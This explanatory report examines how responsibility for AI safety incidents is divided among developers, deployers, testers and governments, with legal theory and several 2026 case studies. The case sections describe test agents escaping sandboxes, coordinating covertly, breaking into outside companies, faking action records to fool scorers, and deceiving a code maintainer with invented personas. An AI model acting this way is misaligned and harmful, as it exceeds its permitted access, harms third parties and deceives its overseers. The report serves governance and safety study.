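# Who Is Responsible for AI Safety Incidents: Developers, Deployers, Governments and the Case for International Cooperation

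## Who is involved in an AI incident and what each can be asked to do

An AI safety incident is an event in which the behaviour or use of an AI system causes harm, or breaches limits in a way that could have caused harm. An event that could have caused harm but did not is a near miss. Responsibility usually falls on more than one organisation, because the company that trains a model, the firm that builds a product on it and the institution that offers the product to the public are often separate, and sometimes in different countries. There is no general agreement on what each of them owes to the people affected.

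Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the definitions of an AI incident in use and found that they differ on whether to include near misses. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states that sets common standards, counts only events that led to harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes events that nearly did. Statutes differ in a similar way. Older high-risk industries routinely collect near misses because they reveal hazards before anyone is injured. AI has no widely adopted system for doing this.

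### A hospital chatbot and the parties around it

Suppose a hospital puts a chatbot on its website to tell patients how urgently they need care. The hospital bought it from a software firm, which wrote its instructions and designed its screens. The chatbot runs on a general-purpose language model that a company in another country trained and keeps on its own servers. A man types that his chest is tight and his left arm aches, and the chatbot suggests an appointment next week.

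The company that trained the model is the developer. The software firm is an integrator because it builds the model into a product. The hospital is the deployer because it puts the model to use, and the man is the user. An outside tester (a company or a public institute) may have measured what the model can do. Usually more than one regulator is involved. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes a similar chain in which a hospital uses a tool for reading lung X-rays that contains another company's voice-recognition model. Separate British regulators oversee the safety of the device, the patients' data and the quality of care. Two governments are also involved, those of the developer's home state and the affected state, where the harm occurs.

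One organization can have several roles. A developer that runs its own model is also the deployer, and a hospital that built everything in-house would have most of the roles.

This is a near miss if the man ignores the advice and takes a taxi to the emergency department in time, and an incident with a victim if he waits and dies. Either way, there are six possible duties, and different parties are able to carry them out.

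| Duty | What it means for the chatbot | Who is able to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Try out messages about chest pain before launch and fix bad answers | Developer, integrator and hospital, with help from an outside tester |
| Detect | Notice the bad advice in the logs or through a complaint | Hospital and patient; the developer, if it monitors traffic |
| Report | Tell the regulator, the suppliers and other hospitals | Hospital first, then the companies above it |
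| Contain | Switch off the chatbot, or block such answers in the model | Hospital for its own site, developer for every customer |
| Investigate | Reconstruct what the model received and produced | Regulator, using records from all three organisations |
| Repair | Compensate the family and correct the fault | Whoever is liable for the money; developer or integrator for the fault |

The division of roles between deployer and developer matters for containment. The hospital can take its chatbot offline within minutes, but that doesn't protect other hospitals using the same model. The developer could protect all of them at once, but it may not know that anything has happened until somebody tells it. Brown therefore wants two-way channels, so that deployers can report faults up the supply chain and developers can warn everyone downstream. Incidents are also hard to investigate because models change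 with each update. Brown cites research that ranks a saved, time-stamped copy of the system as it was when the harm occurred as the most important accountability mechanism. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether forty hospitals receiving the same bad answer from the same model counts as one incident or forty.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Two people can agree on every fact about the chatbot and still disagree about who was responsible, because they use "responsible" in different senses. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

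Causal responsibility means being a cause, though not necessarily the main one. One suggested test is whether the contribution was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. Role-responsibility means having a task or duty, and it exists before anything goes wrong. Legal liability is exposure to punishment or a claim for compensation. Moral responsibility has two stages. An outcome is attributable to those who caused it, could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen it. They are also accountable, and so open to blame, if they failed to meet a duty or take ordinary care for others.

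The paper applies all this to a hypothetical collision at sea. An operator in a control room on shore is steering a crewless cargo ship and sees that it is heading for a vessel with people on board. The connection drops before the operator can act, and the ship switches to autonomous mode. It is raining hard, and salt covers the poorly maintained camera lenses. The collision-avoidance software can handle some loss of image quality but not this much, and it fails to classify the other vessel in time. Its crew expect the ship to obey the rules of navigation. By the time they realise it will not, they cannot get out of the way, and several die.

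The lost connection, the salt, the software's failure and the manufacturer's earlier decision that the system was safe to install all helped cause the incident. Porter and colleagues assume that the communications provider, the remote operator, the ship's owner, the ship's manufacturer, the sensor manufacturer and the company behind the collision-avoidance system all had legal duties. The software had a task, but it cannot owe a duty or pay damages because it is neither a legal person nor, in their view, a moral agent.

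Liability depends partly on what a lawyer can prove. Tracing the software's failure to a person or company may be extremely complicated, which gives the families a reason to pursue whoever made or maintained the cameras. In the scenario, a defective-product claim against the ship's manufacturer succeeds. Blame is distributed differently. The operator is not to blame for failing to send a command over a dead connection, but could be to blame for not alerting the other crew if there was a way to do so. The owner could have foreseen the danger of dirty lenses and had them cleaned.

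Someone is normally liable or to blame for an incident only if they helped cause it, although an employer can be liable for an employee's wrong without having contributed to it. Helping to cause an incident is not enough for either liability or blame. NHS England has advised people who investigate patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because readers hear blame in it. Keeping cause, liability and blame separate lets an investigator list every cause without accusing anyone, and lets a law oblige the hospital to report the chest-pain case without implying that the hospital was at fault.

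### Grounds for giving someone a duty

People usually argue that a duty should fall on one party rather than another because that party controls the cause, has access to the information, profits from the activity, can pay for the harm, or can avoid it most cheaply.

In the hospital case, control is divided because the developer can retrain the model, the integrator can rewrite its instructions, and the hospital can switch it off. Information is also divided, since the hospital knows its patients and how many nurses work at night, while the developer knows how it trained and tested the model. The argument from profit is that those who earn from a risky activity should also bear its losses, so that the product's price reflects the harm it does. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* proposes something close to this for physical injuries in the United States. It would create a federal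 compensation scheme modelled on workers' compensation, with the cost of cover included in the price customers pay.

When several parties could take a precaution against an accident, the law should put the loss on the "cheapest avoider", the one who can take it at the lowest cost. This idea comes from Guido Calabresi, an American judge and law professor. Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, ranks Calabresi's 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents* as the most important work of the past half-century on the theory of tort, the law of civil wrongs. On Calabresi's view, the aim is to minimize the sum of accident losses and safety costs, rather than to eliminate accidents. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003), a precaution that removes an expected injury of $100 is worth taking if it costs $90 but not if it costs $110.

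A judge may not know which party that is. Kennedy and Fisher (2006), in *Introduction to Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed*, explain that this matters less when the parties can bargain cheaply, because they can then shift the burden among themselves. The hospital and its suppliers can do that by contract, at least in theory, though Brown points out that small deployers often have little power to negotiate with large developers. The patient takes no part in these negotiations.

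The ability to pay for an accident differs from the ability to prevent one cheaply, although people often confuse the two. Calabresi (2005), in *Neologisms Revisited*, lists four functions of accident law: reducing the combined cost of accidents and safety, distributing losses fairly, spreading them across people and over time, and keeping administrative costs down. A wealthy company can spread losses well but may still be badly placed to prevent them.

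In medicine, the grounds for responsibility can point to different people. Suppose a doctor follows a wrong recommendation from an AI system and a patient is harmed. Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, would concentrate liability on whoever is best able to observe, evaluate and govern the risk at scale. That will often be a company upstream. The doctor looks like the cheapest avoider, having been the last person able to stop the error, apparently with little effort. But Segal argues that the doctor has no meaningful control over risks that arise in the training data and the design of the model, and cannot see how it errs across a whole population of patients.

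In finance, the opposite can be true. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a brokerage using a generic model is far better placed than the model's developer to avoid breaches of securities law, because the brokerage has a compliance team. The two positions are compatible if responsibility depends on whether the deployer has the means to check the output. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) finds a related condition in a theoretical model. Making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system, and the best arrangement may change as the technology develops. By that reasoning, holding a doctor liable does little good if the doctor has no time to check the output.

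### The problem of many hands

Suppose the developer trained its model to sound reassuring, the integrator cut a standard warning so that answers would fit on a phone screen, and the hospital let the service run overnight with no nurse reading the transcripts. Each decision looks defensible alone, but together they lead to a death, and each organisation can truthfully say that the other two contributed to it.

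AI incidents are an example of the problem of many hands, in which so many people and groups contribute to an outcome that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for it. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to a 1980 work by the political theorist Dennis Thompson. People in the industry seem to experience it that way. Brown cites interviews with 27 AI practitioners who readily acknowledged harms but regarded dealing with them as the job of someone else, almost always elsewhere in the chain of production.

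In these conditions, blame may fall on the nearest person, whom Porter and colleagues call a "liability sink", a term borrowed from research on doctors. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment. She alone was held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures. Prosecutors did not charge the Uber division that ran the vehicle.

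Detection is also spread across several actors, since none of them can see every sign of harm. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. Some of those people may have worked for the provider, so the figure reflects the limits of automated monitoring more than the limits of what developers know. It is still evidence against any scheme that relies on the developer's software to detect incidents.

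The usual remedy is to settle the roles in advance. Ryan and colleagues propose mapping them to find duties that nobody holds, duties that two parties each assume the other is performing, and duties that the holder hasn't been told about. Porter and colleagues add that a fairly assigned duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable, and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. The achievability criterion rules out expecting a driver to take over an automated car instantly, and probably also expecting one nurse to check every overnight transcript. Thompson proposed adding bodies with a duty of oversight and separating conflicting duties. The proposal to separate duties applies directly to a company that both sells a model and investigates its failures.

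### By control, or from the top of the chain

*How Shared Responsibilities Keep AI Accountability Aligned With Innovation*, by the software trade association BSA, argues that each company should be responsible for what it can control. BSA says that a developer can assess the risks of training a model, that a deployer best understands the risks of using it, and that rules that blur these roles hold companies responsible for things they did not do. It accepts a duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. It rejects strict liability, under which a company pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. BSA argues that if a bakery undercooks its pies and customers fall ill, the egg supplier should not be liable.

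Brown asks who can most easily identify a risk and who can act on it. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, Brown's answer is mainly the developer, which alone can change the model and can also monitor and restrict its use. A flaw in a widely used model reaches every product that depends on it, and small firms downstream may lack the staff to find it. Brown draws on a 1916 New York case, *MacPherson v. Buick*, in which the court held that a carmaker could not sell a car without testing its component parts, because neither the buyer nor the dealer had any real insight into how it was made. Deployers are still responsible for human oversight and for testing the model for their particular use, because they know the setting.

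Both sides appeal to control, so much depends on what kind of product a model is. In *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, a record of a discussion in Singapore, Norhashim frames the choice as whether to treat the developer as a supplier of raw materials or a maker of components. The developer is more like a component maker the more its design choices shape the final product and the less anyone else can know about the product's flaws. The egg comparison is weak here because a baker knows how long to cook an egg, whereas a hospital does not know when a language model will go wrong unless the developer tells it. But BSA's argument still has some merit, because the developer of a model with thousands of uses cannot foresee them all, as Brown concedes.

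Upstream duties are also harder to enforce across borders. Brown notes that British deployers will probably be in Britain, while the developers may be beyond the reach of British regulators. In the hospital case, the developer's home state has most of the power to compel it, but the patient's family and the regulator looking for answers are in the affected state.

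## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: a developer testing its own model

In an incident in July 2026, OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, held nearly all the duties that three organisations had to divide in the hospital example. It had trained the models involved and was running them in a test. The models got out of the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test.

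### From a note in May to the disclosure in July

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, a model must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a string of text as proof. The models worked as agents, using software tools to take actions over many steps. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from reaching outside systems. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from a shared internal store that ran on Artifactory, a JFrog product.

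The agents used the store as a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August 2026, the first message dates from 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own. They could do this without exploiting a security flaw because OpenAI had given them a shared login. By 26 May some had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and a month later agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over the store.

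On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the store offline. Staff investigating the outage the next day found signs of an administrator-level break-in. They took the store down, rebuilt it, closed the route they knew about and told JFrog about the flaw. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

Within about a day, agents were back on the internet by a different route and soon had a new message board. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used stolen logins and unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run code on 41 of its production servers. They gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and copied four private code repositories.

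Hugging Face shut the intruders out on 13 July and announced a security incident on 16 July. It had also contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity in OpenAI's research systems, where agents had also been breaking in. Staff investigating this found Hugging Face logins among the agents' files. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the logins after the intrusion into its systems. OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident the next day.

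OpenAI then brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched were on the main message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

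Much of the activity involved tasks that may have no solution. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents had worked out within hours how to generate the proof for any task. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the proof, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

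### Prevention, detection and the warnings in May and June

Prevention was mostly OpenAI's job, since nobody outside the company could know what the agents were doing. OpenAI ran the models without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products, with good reason, since a test with the filters on would partly measure the filters. But this left the sandbox as the main barrier, which had an opening into a store that every agent shared.

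OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a later experiment in which models ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. Their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. This is reassuring for customers, but it helps less with tests of a model's full capabilities, where the isolation has to contain the model without those instructions and software.

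OpenAI did worst at detection. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not have to stop. The outage followed, and OpenAI says the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July. They seem to have treated the problem as a compromised piece of software, and they let the tests resume once staff had repaired it.

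By OpenAI's own account, some of its responders identified the message board, and eight days later the people in charge of the response failed to see it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as having "missed and failed to act on" several warnings, which seems fair. Ryan and colleagues' advice to look for duties that nobody holds applies within a company as well as between companies. Apparently nobody was responsible for passing reports of strange model behaviour to the people who handled break-ins. OpenAI now says that such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into either its safety or its security categories, and that it will name the teams that must respond and the people who can stop a run.

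OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags trouble. It covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. OpenAI claims that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the software after the breach, when it knew what to look for, and METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the claim. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June the people who received one let the run continue. A new rule for the most severe alerts may therefore matter more than the software. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

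### Who could have contained it

In May 2026, before any of this was public, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) argued that, without significant regulation, developers are the only parties likely to stop an AI system that is working against human control while stopping it would disrupt no more than a single data centre.

This holds up well as a claim about who has the means. Hugging Face locked the agents out of its systems a week before OpenAI knew there was a connection, so a victim can contain an incident for itself. But the agents kept running, and only OpenAI could switch them off. Its staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July and blocked it completely the next day. By 25 July, OpenAI had halted all training and use of the main model. It then found another version from the same family, which it shut down on 29 July.

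The claim looks weaker as a prediction of what developers will do. OpenAI had the means to stop the agents in May and again in June. The attack in July slowed partly because of luck. METR found that a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators it had identified, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why.

The incident is also an imperfect test because Gruetzemacher had in mind systems that deliberately undermine human control and could cause a catastrophe, whereas these agents were trying to pass an exam. They come closer to what the paper calls accidental loss of control, which includes groups of agents that coordinate in ways nobody planned. For such cases it recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. The events of 19 July support this recommendation, since agents took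 administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster in the hours between the alert and the first shutdowns. The 30-minute rule still depends on a person, although OpenAI says it is working towards automatic shutdown. If the law required circuit breakers, the developer would still control the shutdown system but could no longer choose to wait before stopping the agents.

### Hugging Face, JFrog and the makers of the test

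Hugging Face's weaknesses helped cause the incident. Flaws in its software let the agents in, and once they could run code on one server, they gained administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. That suggests the barriers between its systems were too weak. The 14 logins were in a public dataset on its platform, and a platform can scan for leaked passwords. OpenAI expects criminals to use similar groups of agents soon, so a company in Hugging Face's position will need better defences, whoever was to blame this time.

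The case against holding Hugging Face responsible is stronger. The flaws were previously unknown, and Hugging Face had no way to see that a test was going wrong inside another company. OpenAI could have prevented the harm at far lower cost than anyone else, because stopping one run would have ended the danger to every outside company. Hugging Face also did what a victim can do by cutting off the attack within days and telling the public before it knew who was responsible. Its obligations are to its own users, who trusted it with private data.

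JFrog's position is similar. The sandbox failed partly because Artifactory had several unknown flaws, and customers rely on a supplier to find those. But OpenAI chose to put this product between its agents and the internet. METR understands that Artifactory is not explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate, and the first message board did not require a flaw. The commentator Dubach also distinguishes the flaw from the system design, in which a permitted piece of software became a path to the internet. The timing also counts against OpenAI, which knew by 6 July that its agents could find new flaws in Artifactory and restarted the tests a day later with a rebuilt copy of the same product. The court in the 1916 Buick case expected a carmaker to test the parts it bought, and OpenAI was in the same position as the carmaker.

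ExploitGym's creators also share some of the causal responsibility. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. METR considers this understandable, because it is often hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable. But OpenAI had results showing which tasks its models had never solved, and could have removed those tasks or rewarded agents for stopping.

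### Reporting and repair

OpenAI told JFrog about the first flaw on 6 July, a day after finding the break-in. It told Hugging Face on 20 July, as soon as it had evidence of a link. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that OpenAI also notified authorities in the European Union, and that officials in California said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

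The public waited longer for details. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more information, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. Hugging Face's chief executive called for transparency too, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Hugging Face published its technical account on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI did. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) found Hugging Face's account the more technical of the two, with code and evidence from the company's systems. OpenAI left out the exact prompt it had given the agents.

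The companies whose systems had failed all took part in the repairs. Hugging Face replaced stolen logins, and JFrog worked with OpenAI to test patches for Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt the affected research systems, tightened its sandboxes and paused part of the training of its newest models. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August. These measures address the faults but not compensation, which is left to the lawsuits over the incident.

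### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI ran its own investigation, and the security company CrowdStrike checked key findings. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research conducted the outside study of the agents' behaviour. Their visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data, and they spent six days on its premises in total.

OpenAI limited the study to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards in May and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, nearly all about what the agents did and why. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators state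 that, apart from the removals they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

In late July, METR had described what a thorough investigation of this kind would require, and The Decoder summarised the list. METR got less than it had described, which reflects poorly on OpenAI.

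| What METR says a full investigation needs | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model, which OpenAI had locked away |
| Complete records of what the agents did | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, since the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
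| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

METR acknowledges further limits. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. It made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained faked records of actions, because agents had been practising ways to deceive the scorer. The fakes the investigators found were small and obvious, but better ones would have been harder to spot.

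The investigators say in a footnote that they knew a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and nothing in the report suggests that they shouldn't. But investigators who need the company's goodwill for the next case have a conflict of interest, however careful they are.

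In OpenAI's defence, it gave the investigators more time and data than it had first agreed to, and METR considers the exercise a strong precedent. The study provides good evidence of what the agents did but almost none of what people at OpenAI did, which matters more for responsibility. OpenAI is the only source for the account of the late-May sighting, the decision on 27 June and the response on 5 July.

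### An investigator with legal powers

In September 2026 two critics, Arnold and Llerena, objected that the only known outside examination had taken place "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent", Common Dreams reported. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and work with specialists such as METR. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States and can issue subpoenas. They accept that the breach was less severe than a plane crash, but expect worse incidents to follow.

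GovAI identifies the same gap in existing law. Current reporting rules do not reliably lead to an independent investigation, and the European rules do not require one even after a company has notified the authorities. In October the White House assigned an official to design a process for developers to report incidents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*), but a company that reports an incident is still left to investigate itself.

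A public investigator could have asked for the main model, run it under controlled conditions and chosen its own dates. But it would need enough computing power to read thousands of very long transcripts, preferably with models from a developer that was not under investigation. It would also have to protect trade secrets, which OpenAI gave as its reason for several redactions. Companies might become slower to volunteer information, or more careful about what their staff write down. That risk is a reason to combine compulsory powers with protection for people who report near misses. It does not seem enough to justify letting the company involved choose the investigator, dates and questions.

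Members of both parties in the US Congress have since proposed a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The board's usefulness in a case like this one would depend largely on whether it could demand internal records, including whatever the on-call staff wrote on 27 June when they advised against stopping the run.

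## Tests run by outside laboratories and by a government institute

OpenAI both built the models that attacked Hugging Face and ran the test, so it could have intervened at almost every stage. Developers often have outsiders run such tests. An outside tester may try things the developer never thought of, and people have more reason to believe its results. But the tester then controls the model's environment, while the developer controls how the model tends to behave and the safeguards that come with it. In several tests disclosed during 2026, models targeted real people and companies while one organisation was relying on the other to restrain them.

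### The UK institute's July test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that measures what advanced models can do. In July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must find a protected piece of data. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, made by the American company Anthropic.

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute gave the agents open internet access, partly so that they could download tools. These agents therefore didn't have to break out of the test environment to reach the internet. The institute also switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking requests, as OpenAI had done in its own test. Both decisions were common practice among testers who wanted to see a model's full abilities.

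Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer into approving the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, though it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

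On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended every run within an hour, but the alarm came from general network monitoring because AISI had nothing monitoring the test itself as it ran. The institute told GitHub and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. AISI published its account on 4 August.

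AISI is fairly open about its own part. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, although agents in other runs misbehaved even with the instructions they needed. AISI had also never told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It had thought this unnecessary because it was relying on Anthropic's alignment training, which is meant to make a model respect limits. AISI concedes that its choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree". That seems too mild, because it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations and could easily have used them here.

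### The replay and Anthropic's assessment

Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated "personas". If it sincerely believed this, most of the fault would lie with the test, which mixed a fictional network with the real internet. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested for AISI whether the model had believed it.

Long tasks produce more text than a model can process at once, so the software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model continued from the edited summary, with a simulator in place of the internet.

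Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers instead stopped and asked it, the model answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone, once it had about four clarifications. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" worked much better, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

This result largely rules out an honest mistake by the model. The model could give the right answer about the maintainer and still attack, which is a fault in the model that Anthropic is responsible for fixing. But the result also counts against AISI, because the intervention that worked was a plain prohibition, and the July test didn't include one. The experiment can't show how the model would have responded to a prohibition in its original instructions, where a tester would normally put one.

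AISI then tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios in which attacking an outsider was a tempting shortcut. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 1% and 0.3%. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason for the improvement, which could be better training or a better ability to notice tests. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newer Claude models suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. They do not attribute the improvement to training, and say they know too little about the training to give a firm explanation.

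Outside testers such as AISI can show that a model has a dangerous disposition, but only the developer has the records that might explain where the disposition came from.

Anthropic first responded publicly by calling for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). It later judged its own model much more harshly, calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of the 43 runs as containing unsanctioned actions. It also records that AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, which was the institute's standard practice at the time but no longer is.

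The two organisations shared transcripts and discussed results as they worked, then published their findings on the same day in October. Both concentrated on the model, which was Anthropic's part in the matter. AISI covered its own decisions as the tester in the August report and a separate post on security, so the main public account of those decisions comes from AISI itself.

### Irregular's tests of Claude and Gemini

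On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its records for similar cases and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. All three involved test environments belonging to Irregular, an outside company that builds and helps run such tests.

Anthropic's instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company attributes this to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and maintains that neither knew about it. The consequences differed from case to case:

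- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and attacked a real one with the same name. It took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry. Fifteen outside systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used stolen credentials to get into a security company's infrastructure.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

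The earliest of these incidents dated from April. On 27 July, three days after identifying the break-ins, Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to reach the three organisations. It reached two of them that day, and neither had noticed anything. It was still trying to contact the third when it disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July.

The search had also missed a batch of transcripts. While gathering records for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. The victims waited about seven months to be notified. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

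Anthropic had the transcripts all along, so it could have found the intrusions without Irregular's help. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its work on containing and monitoring agents had left out evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests were over.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, which left Irregular with much of the blame. In September it withdrew that judgement, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now found that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. It also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, which it had not mentioned in July. The research model's decision to stop had encouraged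 the company in July, but now looked partly like luck, because the model kept attacking in most of the reruns. Anthropic deserves some credit for a revision that makes its own product look worse, and the September version is probably closer to the truth.

Irregular also ran the test in which Google's Gemini models broke into three companies' servers in May. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) says that the environment was apparently misconfigured and that Gemini reportedly took no information. Google confirmed the incidents in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) noted that Google was by then one of the few AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accused Google of keeping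 the matter quiet for months.

Adkins, speaking for Google, said that the incidents showed the importance of training powerful models to behave responsibly, according to i24NEWS's *Google says Gemini accessed external companies’ systems during cybersecurity test* (2026). Kerns thought the details pointed to human error. Both can be right, since either a sealed network or a more careful model would have prevented the break-ins.

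A tester that works for several developers can repeat the same mistake with each of them. The OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, also lists models from OpenAI and Meta among those that reached outside systems in tests run by Irregular. Brown argues that a flaw in a widely used model reaches every product built on it, and the argument applies equally to widely used testers. If anyone had noticed the Gemini intrusions in May and told Irregular's other clients, Anthropic could have checked its own tests about two months earlier.

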